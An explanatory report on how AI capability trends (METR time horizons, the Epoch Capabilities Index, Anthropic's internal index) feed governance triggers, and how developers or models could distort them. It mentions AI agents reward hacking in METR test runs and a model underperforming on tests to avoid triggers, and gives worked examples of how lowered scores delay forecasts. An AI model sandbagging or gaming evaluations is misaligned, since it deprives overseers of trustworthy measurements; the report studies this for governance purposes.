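# How developers and AI models could distort the capability trends used in AI governance

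## How AI capability is tracked over time and who relies on the trend

A capability trend line is fitted to measurements of AI capability over time and extended to predict the capability of later models. Evaluators test each new model, turn the results into a single number, plot it against a date and draw a line through the strongest models so far. Forecasters use the line to estimate when AI will be able to do a given kind of work. Companies and governments also use such numbers in threshold triggers, which are rules that require an action, such as new safeguards or a pause, once a measured value or growth rate reaches a set level.

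The companies that build the models also decide when to release them, how outsiders can run them and which scores to publish. Each decision can shift a data point in the capability trend, and a few such shifts can change a forecast or determine whether a governance trigger is met.

### From a trained model to a dot on the chart

The best-known trend line comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its vertical axis shows the time horizon of AI agents, which is the length of task that METR predicts an agent will complete a set share of the time, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. An agent is a model plus a "scaffold", the software that gives it tools and lets it work through many steps. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than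 people on the tasks they complete.

For example, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, to its chart on 20 February. By early March, the chart showed a time horizon of about 12 hours for the model. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also describes the steps between a model's release and its appearance on the chart.

A model enters the trend only if someone decides to test it. METR has limited capacity, prioritizes evaluations relevant to the risks of autonomous AI, and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 all had no figure from METR.

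The next step is elicitation, the effort put into getting a model's best performance in a test. METR's staff try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability, such as a tool the model can't call properly. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, for about a thousand runs in all. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). A poor scaffold or a tight limit makes the same model look weaker.

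Software scores the runs, and METR searches them for reward hacking, which means getting a test scored as passed without doing the task as intended. Human reviewers decide which of the flagged runs to re-score. *Progress Report* (2026) recorded that agents had cheated in some of the apparently successful runs on METR's longer tasks, so a lenient reviewer and a strict one would give the same model different horizons.

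Estimating how long tasks take humans also involves judgement. For the original version of the chart, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used more than 800 timed human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. One of the paper's main authors later wrote, in a METR note on the method's limits, that an arithmetic mean would have raised the averages by about 25%. Some tasks have no reliable human time, so METR relies on expert estimates for those.

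Finally, METR publishes its estimate once the model is public and the staff are confident in the result, and plots it at the model's release date. The developer chooses that date, so a company that keeps a finished model private for six months moves its point on the chart six months later than it could have been. Because METR publishes only on public models, the model doesn't appear on the chart until then.

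### The time horizon as a fitted curve

To get from a thousand passes and failures to one number, METR fits a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes. Write $t$ for the time a human needs for a task and $h$ for the agent's horizon:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Fitting the curve means finding the $h$ and steepness $\beta$ that best match the runs. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the probability is exactly one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. Kwa and colleagues found it to be roughly a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.86. With that steepness, the agent has about a 12% chance of success on a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon and about an 88% chance on a task a tenth as long.

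A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

The trend line then comes from a second fit, of $\ln h$ against release date. A straight line with slope $b$ means that $h$ grows exponentially, doubling every $\ln 2 / b$. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a speed-up in 2024. A naive extrapolation of their trend reaches a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

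The analyst chooses which models to include in the trend and what shape of curve to fit to them. METR prefers an exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, compares several shapes by how well each predicts data withheld from the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, including the time horizon.

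Equal multiples of human time need not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI, which makes progress harder to judge from the time horizon. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming equal steps, and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. A burst of growth in the horizon can come from models passing through a range where difficulty rises slowly.

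### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Once the best models score near 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish between them, and its scores level off even if models keep improving. To address this, Epoch AI created the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability score.

The idea behind it, item response theory, comes from educational and psychological testing. A test-taker's chance of answering an item correctly depends on the gap between the person's ability and the item's difficulty, and neither is known in advance. In the ECI, AI models take the place of the test-takers and whole benchmarks take the place of the items. With $C$ for a model's capability, $D$ for a benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ for how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, the expected score is

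$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

Epoch AI fits all the $C$s, $D$s and $\alpha$s at once. This works because the sets of benchmarks that different models take overlap. Suppose, with $\alpha$ set to 1, that model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark, while model B scores 88% on the easy one and 27% on a hard one. B's two scores imply that the hard benchmark's difficulty is 3 units higher than the easy one's. A newer model, C, takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. C's capability is therefore 3 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty, compared with 2 for B and 1 for A, and the formula predicts that C would score about 95% on the easy benchmark, which it never took.

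The scores don't determine the scale's starting point or unit size. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that these are set by convention, by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A score means nothing on its own, but differences between models and changes in slope are meaningful. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

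Kwa and colleagues describe their time horizon method as an inversion of item response theory. Human working time sets a task's difficulty before any AI attempts it. The ECI instead estimates difficulty from AI results, so a new batch of scores can slightly shift the values of old models that nobody has retested. Developers also have more influence over the ECI's inputs. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, and some of those results come from developers' own launch documents. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick these results, and tries to dilute the effect with its own test runs and with independent leaderboards, which report results whatever the outcome.

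Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, the AECI, built largely on benchmarks it has not published. AECI levels are not comparable with those on the public index.

### Pretraining loss

Some of the newest proposals track capability by pretraining loss instead of tests. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text at the end of that stage, so lower is better. It is the average, over every token in the text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Developers also report it as log-perplexity. A model that gives the right token a probability of one quarter, on (geometric) average, has a perplexity of 4 and a loss of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

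A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it, so only losses on the same text are comparable. The series that OpenAI published in November 2026 covers 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on one fixed dataset. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) notes that the company drew this dataset from its own codebase and kept it out of training. The loss also does not measure the finished product. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code, solve science problems and behave as assistants.

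### Who uses the lines, and the rules tied to them

Forecasters use the trend most directly. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon any AI model would have at the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run doubling time implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster, and gave 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Seven weeks later, with the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 published, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. More elaborate forecasting models also depend on the trend. The timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a parameter for how much easier or harder each successive doubling of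 the horizon gets. According to the METR note on the method's limits, changing that parameter alone can move the arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

Public bodies mostly learn about the trend through secondary sources. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by some thirty governments, uses METR's time horizons as evidence of how quickly AI agents are improving. Explainers such as *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* draw policy lessons from METR's chart of these horizons. METR itself relies partly on extrapolation to judge whether AI companies pose a near-term risk of losing control of their systems, as METR (2025) said when it announced these judgements.

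Rules need something firmer than a forecast, and they take three forms.

A level trigger fires when a measurement passes a fixed value. Kwa and colleagues noted in 2025 that many frontier developers have committed to basing their safeguards on measured levels of specific capabilities. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed something similar for pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities grow. Each company would adopt "common limits" on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Pachocki argues that developers need a shared metric on which to base shared safety standards (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

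Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for matching safeguards to capabilities, contains a growth-rate trigger, which takes effect when the capability trend becomes steep enough. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the cause must plausibly be AI automating that research rather than more computing power or other inputs. The slope ratio, which is the growth rate of a capability index after a chosen date divided by the rate before it, can therefore affect whether the trigger is met. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far such an acceleration had already gone.

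Legislators have mostly based their thresholds on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at $10^{26}$. Applying these rules doesn't require a capability test, and a developer can work out before training starts whether a model will exceed the threshold.

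Each form of trigger is sensitive to different things. A level trigger can depend on the latest model alone, so an error in one measurement matters a great deal. A growth-rate trigger can tolerate an error that affects every model equally, since the slope stays the same, but it depends on which dates and models are included. A compute trigger is unaffected by anything that happens in testing, but it misses gains from better algorithms. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes public measures that don't rank models: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where a company's computing power goes.

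### What counts as shaping the line

Strategic shaping means making a choice because of its effect on the forecast or the trigger. A developer does this if it delays a release to keep the trend's slope low, or tunes a model for particular benchmarks to make progress look faster to regulators. A model does it if it underperforms on a test because of what a high score would trigger.

The definition depends on the reason for the choice, which outsiders can rarely observe. They see only a data point in an unexpected place, and they have to rule out more ordinary explanations for it.

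Noise is the largest limitation. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at around 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note on limits says its author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Estimates of the trend's slope are more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in human task times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, but the re-analysis lacked the data to check this.

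Honest revisions also move data points, sometimes many at once. When METR (2026) switched to a larger task suite in January, it re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. It left out the rest for reasons such as being unavailable or having been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. It made both changes publicly, explained them and applied them to models from several companies, which are reasonable signs of good faith.

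Ordinary marketing is harder to separate from deliberate distortion. A company that fills its launch post with its most flattering scores wants customers and would do the same if no forecaster or regulator were reading, but its choice of scores still distorts the trend. A useful test is whether the company would have made the same choice if no forecast or policy trigger depended on the trend. Genuine pacing also passes this test. When a developer slows its training because it can't yet monitor its models, the trend flattens, but it accurately reflects the slower progress.

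### Measurement in late 2026

By spring 2026, METR's task suite was becoming too easy to measure the best models reliably. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite. METR's logistic fit needs a mixture of successes and failures to locate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and the suite was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Cotra reported that it had 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 could already solve 14 of them at least some of the time. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

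METR released its replacement suite on 20 November, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluate public models on abilities that matter for automating AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about half the doubling time in the 2025 paper.

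Results were much weaker where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

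OpenAI reported the same kind of gap that week, with its models doing worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original suite. The technology writer Naam (2026) quantified the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% reliability, converting ECI scores into METR's units gives horizons 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. Those multiples compare a converted estimate with company figures for a different and messier mix of work, so they are poor evidence that anyone inflated a benchmark, but they do show how much a forecast depends on which tasks the trend covers. METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain difficult to establish for work that software can't score.

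## How far a few data points can move a forecast or a trigger

Models from the start or end of the period affect a trend line's slope the most, while those from the middle barely affect it. The newest model is always at the end, and its capability is usually also the hardest to measure.

### The influence of one model

Let $t_i$ be the release date of model $i$, $y_i$ its measured capability and $\bar t$ the average release date. Least squares, the usual way of fitting a line, gives the slope

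$$b = \frac{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)\, y_i}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}$$

If someone moves model $k$ by an amount $e$ and leaves the others alone, only one term in the numerator changes. The slope therefore changes by

$$\Delta b = \frac{(t_k - \bar t)\, e}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}$$

Suppose eight models come out at quarterly intervals and their capability rises by three doublings a year. A line fitted to them reaches a threshold nine doublings above the first model 3.0 years after that model's release. The average release date is 0.875 years after the first, the last model comes out 0.875 years after the average, and the squared distances of the release dates from the average add up to 2.625. Lowering the last model's capability by one doubling therefore lowers the line's slope by 0.875/2.625, or a third of a doubling a year. The average capability also drops slightly, and the predicted crossing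 moves to about 3.31 years.

Lowering the last three models' results by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 doublings moves the forecast date for reaching the threshold to about 3.96 years. The wait from the last release to the threshold grows from 15 months to more than 26.

| Change to the data | Slope (doublings a year) | Predicted crossing (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Last model down by 1 doubling | 2.67 | 3.31 |
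| Last three down by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 | 2.19 | 3.96 |
| All eight down by 1 | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| Fourth model down by 1 | 3.05 | 3.01 |
| First model down by 1 | 3.33 | 2.83 |

Lowering all eight models' scores delays the predicted crossing by a third of a year, hardly more than lowering the last score alone. Anyone who wanted to delay the crossing could therefore leave the first seven scores unchanged. Lowering only the first model's score brings the crossing forward because later progress then looks faster, so re-scoring an old model can also move a forecast.

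Outsiders would struggle to notice a shift of one doubling. Even on the larger task suite that METR adopted in January 2026, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spanned about two doublings, from 170 to 729 minutes.

Many trend lines include only models that set a new record. In the example, each model beats the one before by 0.75 doublings. If the last model's score is lowered by a whole doubling, it falls below its predecessor and is excluded, and the forecast returns to 3.0 years. But the three models lowered by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 doublings each still set a record by a quarter of a doubling, so they stay in. The filter therefore removes a single low score but keeps scores that are lowered gradually over several releases, which move the forecast three times as far as the single low score would without the filter. The filter also keeps lucky high scores and discards unlucky low ones, so it biases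 the line slightly upward.

An error in one model's score changes the fitted slope less when the record is longer. For $n$ models released at equal intervals of $d$ years, an error in the newest model's score changes the slope by that error times $6/(n(n+1)d)$. This multiplier is a third for eight quarterly models and less than a tenth for sixteen. For two it is four, because the slope is then the difference between the two scores divided by a quarter of a year. Growth-rate triggers are meant to detect a recent change of pace, so they depend on short stretches of data and are much closer to the two-model case.

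### Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace

The Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold for automated AI research works partly this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives two ways to cross it. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic has since defined as within a factor of five. The second, the growth-rate trigger, is an AI-driven acceleration, such as a doubling of the pace. In March 2025, Anthropic had worded this second condition as a dramatic acceleration in "the rate of effective scaling" and required safeguards if it was met.

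Under the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model that crosses the threshold falls under one of the policy's threat models, in which AI could threaten international security by greatly speeding up research in AI itself or in fields such as weapons. That changes the analysis in Anthropic's Risk Reports, which are public assessments that the company aims to submit to outside review under the policy.

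Anthropic uses the capability trend only as a first check. It reasons that if overall progress has not sped up, AI can't have sped it up. If progress has sped up, staff look for the cause. A lowered data point can therefore end the assessment before anyone looks for a cause, while a raised one only leads staff to look for one, using evidence that is largely private.

The filter can also miss the large AI contribution it is meant to detect, because another source of progress could decline at the same time and leave the total unchanged. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that internal use of recent models had been "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress", which sounds uncomfortably close to this scenario.

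### One model and two slope ratios

Anthropic first published a slope ratio in April 2026, for Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners. To calculate the ratio, Anthropic put about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks on one AECI scale. It then kept only its own models that advanced its frontier, each at its best setting, and fitted one slope before a chosen break date and another after it.

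With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6, it went from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3. Moving the break by one model therefore changes the result from slightly less than a doubling to more than a quadrupling, using the same scores.

A simple model shows why. Suppose the pace never changed, and Mythos Preview was a one-off jump of $J$ points above a line with slope $b$. If the new model arrives $T$ years after the break, the slope between them is about $b + J/T$, and the slope ratio is

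$$R \approx 1 + \frac{J}{bT}$$

In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, published nine days later, the line through the frontier up to Opus 4.6 rose 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview sat 5.8 points above it. Placing the break at Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview, gives a slope ratio of about 3.6. Placing it at Opus 4.5, four and a half months before, gives about 2.2. Anthropic's figures differ because its fit uses every point, but they follow the same pattern. A jump with no change of pace looks like a steep acceleration if the break is recent, and the slope ratio falls below 2 once $T$ exceeds $J/b$, or about five months.

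With the break at Opus 4.6, the later slope depends on a single new model, Mythos Preview. If Anthropic plotted both models at their announcement dates, 61 days apart, each extra AECI point for Mythos Preview adds about six points a year to that slope, or 0.4 to the ratio. Anthropic later gave a 95% interval of 156.2 to 162.8 for the best-scoring version of Mythos Preview, and moving from one end to the other changes the ratio by about 2.5. The interval is this wide partly because most of the benchmarks in the index were too easy for the model, so few of them could help measure its score precisely.

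One new data point hardly moves a single line fitted to all the data. If nine frontier models were spaced equally over the 25 months since Claude 3 Opus, the newest would have a multiplier of about 0.26, so a 5.8-point jump would raise the slope from 13.6 to about 15.1 points per year, or 11%. The writer Benjamin Todd argued informally in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one data point has a minimal effect on the best-guess trend. He thought the most likely explanations for the apparent acceleration were a fluke or an unusually large increase in training compute.

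Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upward but argued that AI was not the cause. Staff who worked on the model told interviewers that people had made the main advances without significant help from AI. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate in public. When it followed up early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions of its own, the contributions turned out to be smaller than reported. However, it followed up only the positive reports.

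Anthropic also argued from productivity. Its technical staff estimated that they were around four times as productive with Mythos Preview as they would be without AI (a geometric mean). Research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale, so Anthropic estimated that overall progress sped up by less than 2×, and thought that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, these figures imply an exponent of about 0.19, and the reported fourfold gain speeds up progress by about 1.3×.

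Todd was more sceptical of the survey but assumed a stronger link between productivity and progress. He cited an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that the true productivity gain was about 1.6×, and estimated that this would speed progress up by about 1.2×. That implies an exponent of nearly 0.4. With that exponent, the staff's fourfold gain would speed progress up by about 1.7×, and a sixfold gain would double its pace. So Anthropic was either a factor of ten away from its threshold or not far short of it, depending on an exponent that outsiders can't check. METR suspected that staff had overestimated their gains, according to comments that Anthropic published in September.

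The causal half of the trigger therefore depends on trust much more than the slope does. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, noted that the company's case already relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal monitoring for acceleration. METR made its own assessment of the question in October. Nothing in the April figures suggests deliberate shaping, since Anthropic published the whole range of ratios, including the one far above two.

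### Which models count

Opus 4.7 was about one point above the old trend line, within the error bars, so anyone who tracked only the Opus models would have seen no bend in April. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz took this as evidence that Mythos Preview was above trend because of its size. Mythos Preview belonged to a new, larger tier of models, and Todd noted that it cost about five times as much to use.

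Claude Opus 4.8 was on the old line too. In July, Claude Opus 5 became the first Opus model to score above it. The trend therefore bends in April if the chart follows Anthropic's best model and in July if it follows the Opus tier. Both choices are valid, since the best model better shows what a company can do, while a fixed tier helps more in separating the effect of better methods from that of bigger models. But a company can influence which series looks continuous by introducing, renaming or retiring tiers.

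| Model | First AECI estimate (95% interval) | Estimate in September | Role in the slope ratio at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | 159.5 | New frontier point |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) | 160.7 | Left out as non-frontier |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | 162.0 (158.2 to 169.0) | 162.0 | Described as advancing the frontier |

Deciding which models count as the frontier also involves judgement. Opus 5 had the highest estimate to date, but Anthropic left it out of the slope ratio and described it as statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5. Two months later, Anthropic called Opus 5 "our previous frontier". This inconsistency did not obviously benefit the company. Opus 5 scored less than a point above Mythos 5 after about a month, so including it would, if anything, have lowered the ratio.

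A company's frontier also differs from the field's. On the public index, Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives the model 157 points and third place at its release, behind an OpenAI model from March with 160. Todd reported that outside estimates put Mythos Preview at around 161 on the public scale, roughly on the field's trend, while on Anthropic's own chart it represented six months of progress in two months. He suggested that Anthropic had been behind on the public index and caught up. This fits better than his other guess, that the two indexes contained different mixes of tests, because the outside estimate was converted from Anthropic's own scores, so the mix can't explain much of the gap. A company that is catching up can double its own pace without changing the field's trend.

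Anthropic argued in June that if the bend had marked the start of a compounding acceleration, the later model Mythos 5 would have been further above the old line than Mythos Preview was. Instead, the two models were above the line by similar amounts. By September Anthropic was describing the April jump as a one-time event that had shifted the whole line upward, and the September estimates are consistent with that. Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 points higher than Mythos 5 after about three months. The old slope predicts a gain of 3.4 points over that period, and a doubled slope predicts 6.8. Because each model's score has an interval of eight points or more, this is modest evidence against a doubling.

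### How a trigger misfires

If a forecast predicts a threshold crossing too late, a rule based on it can take effect too late. Suppose a company plans to start work on new safeguards a year before the predicted crossing. In the eight-model example with three models' results lowered, it would start about two weeks before the actual crossing.

Real acceleration also takes time to show. If Anthropic's pace doubled from 13.6 to 27.2 points a year, more than four months would pass before a new model scored five points above the old trend line, a gap only about half the width of the error bars on its recent models. Anthropic acknowledges that its internal indicators lag and that it would struggle to measure very recent acceleration. Waiting five months would have ruled out a one-off jump the size of Mythos Preview's, but it would also have delayed catching a true doubling by about as long.

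Some triggers never fire because their baseline moves with the data. If progress speeds up by 30% every year, comparing each year with the one before always gives a ratio of 1.3, even though the pace after three years is 2.2 times the original. The wording of Anthropic's policy guards against this by fixing the baseline in the period before AI contributed much to research. The published slope-ratio test offers less protection. It puts the break at one of the last three models before the newest, so each release moves some recent, faster growth into the baseline.

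An automatic rule with a limit of 2 and a break at Opus 4.6 would have triggered in April 2026. That would have been a false alarm, according to Anthropic's later reading of the evidence. The same rule with a break at Opus 4.5 would not have triggered, so someone who chooses the break after seeing the data can decide whether the rule triggers.

A trigger can also single out the wrong model. Anthropic argued that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so any AI contribution came from earlier models. Mythos Preview's own contribution to research could only show up in its successors. Opus 4.7 provides little evidence of this contribution, because it came out only seven weeks after Mythos Preview became available inside the company. The argument is sound, but a company can repeat it at every release, because a model's effect on research only becomes visible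 after the company has moved on to a newer one. A rule that allows the argument needs some way to go back and apply safeguards to the earlier model.

### Honest revisions move the line too

METR's January 2026 task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, changed the trend although the models stayed the same. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to reward-hack or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31.

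An honest change of tasks cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which means 26% more doublings a year. One version of GPT-4, near the start of the trend line, lost 57% of its estimated horizon, or about 1.2 doublings. GPT-5, near the end, gained 55%, or about 0.6. By the influence formula, both changes steepen the slope. Five more doublings, roughly the distance from Opus 4.5 to a horizon of one working month, would take 825 days at the old rate and 655 at the new one. That makes the forecast date nearly six months earlier, a larger shift than lowering one model caused in the eight-model example.

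The start date mattered too. Measured since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, partly because METR could not retest the oldest models and carried over their earlier estimates. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says it had no rigid criteria for selecting them. The new doubling time is within the old confidence interval, but this offers limited reassurance because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks were the same.

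Anthropic's numbers also shift, because each new edition of the AECI refits every model. Refitting lowered Mythos 5 from 161.3 to 159.5 between June and September, but it lowered Opus 5 by a similar amount, so the comparison between them barely changed. Correcting a single test can change a trend more. In June Anthropic found that scores on a test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model had depended on which processor each run used. On fixed hardware, Opus 4.7's speedup rose from 35× to 51×, while Opus 4.5's stayed at about 16×. Even though Anthropic corrected all the recent models together and published both sets of numbers, the apparent progress from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 grew from a factor of 2.1 to 3.1.

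Revisions like these limit what anyone can infer from a bend alone. A reasonable change of tasks can produce a slope ratio of about 1.3, so no one could detect a deliberate distortion of that size from the data. A ratio of 4.3 is harder to produce by revision, although a recent break combined with one noisy score can produce it.

### Whether the units mean anything

A more basic objection is that a bend in the trend may come from the scale and not from the models. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has consistent units. A claim about pace needs an interval scale, on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. On Lewis's view, AI measures can at best rank models reliably, without showing how much better one model is than another.

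The objection applies directly to the slope ratio. Changing a scale's zero point or unit size doesn't affect the ratio, because both slopes change by the same factor, but stretching some parts of the scale more than others does affect it. If a time horizon doubles every four months, its slope ratio is always 1 when measured in doublings. Measured in hours, its growth rate also doubles every four months, so a trigger set at a ratio of 2 soon fires even though the trend hasn't changed. Lewis shows that hours can't be units of capability in any ordinary sense. In the data he used, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had 719, so one version update would count as more progress than the entire history of AI before it.

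The ECI has no such explosive growth, but its units depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses to turn scores into capability. On that curve, going from 88% to 98% on a benchmark counts for nearly twice as much as going from 27% to 50%. On a straight line, it would count for less than half as much. Lewis points out that the two shapes fitted the data about equally well in Epoch AI's own comparison. He concedes that the choice makes little difference to the broad picture, since a model's ECI correlates at about 0.97 with its simple rank. It could matter more at the top of the scale, where few tests are hard enough and where triggers apply.

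The acceleration in 2024 appears in both the ECI and METR's time horizon, and researchers treat the two measures as corroborating each other. Lewis's more damaging argument is that newer benchmarks could make steady progress look like an acceleration if they favour what newer models are good at. Around 2024, developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and benchmark designers released many new tests in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones.

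METR's suite also joins two different kinds of task. Its easiest quarter consists mostly of very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks with many steps. Small gains in reliability on each step add up to large gains on these longer tasks. A model that improves from 95% to 98% reliability per step improves from 36% to 67% on a twenty-step task. METR's trend steepens at about the point where models move from the short tasks to the long ones. WeirdML, a single benchmark that separates models less sharply, shows no acceleration.

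Lewis rightly calls this case "far from conclusive". Real acceleration would produce much the same pattern, and he did not refit the ECI without the newer benchmarks, an obvious test. His argument weakens the claim that two independent measures found the same bend, but it does not establish that progress stayed steady.

Lewis's argument is also weaker against the Mythos Preview comparison than it first appears, because some of that evidence depends only on how the index ranks the models. Mythos Preview reached a level in April that no Opus model reached until Opus 5 in July, and stretching the scale can't change that order or the three-month gap. Such leads and lags hold as long as the index ranks the models correctly, even if Lewis is right about everything else. Anthropic's threshold, however, depends on a claim that the pace doubled, which stretching the scale could change.

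A regulator could still write a workable trigger by fixing the index, the tests, the baseline and the break in advance. "Doubled" would then mean doubled on that index, whether or not capability has natural units. But the choice of tests would set the units. Anthropic names benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty, and says that a different reasonable selection could raise or lower Mythos Preview's score. A company that supplies most of the tests in its own index, as Anthropic does, is therefore also choosing the units for its own trigger.

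## Who gains from a higher or a lower trend line

A company that can shift its own data points has reasons to move them in either direction. Investors, customers and potential recruits favour companies whose models score highly. But a high score can also attract regulators, show rivals that a method works, or oblige the company to adopt safeguards it promised for models at that level. Most of the theory about such choices comes from economists' earlier studies of factory managers, salesmen and company accounts.

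### High scores for customers, low scores for regulators

A company can want the same model to score high on commercial tests and low on tests of dangerous capabilities. Customers look at tests of coding, science and office work, while regulators care more about whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or could automate AI research. If the company puts great effort into elicitation for the commercial tests and little into the danger tests, it gets both results without publishing a false number. A company may also put less effort into danger tests without intending to influence regulators, because those tests need rare specialists and earn no revenue.

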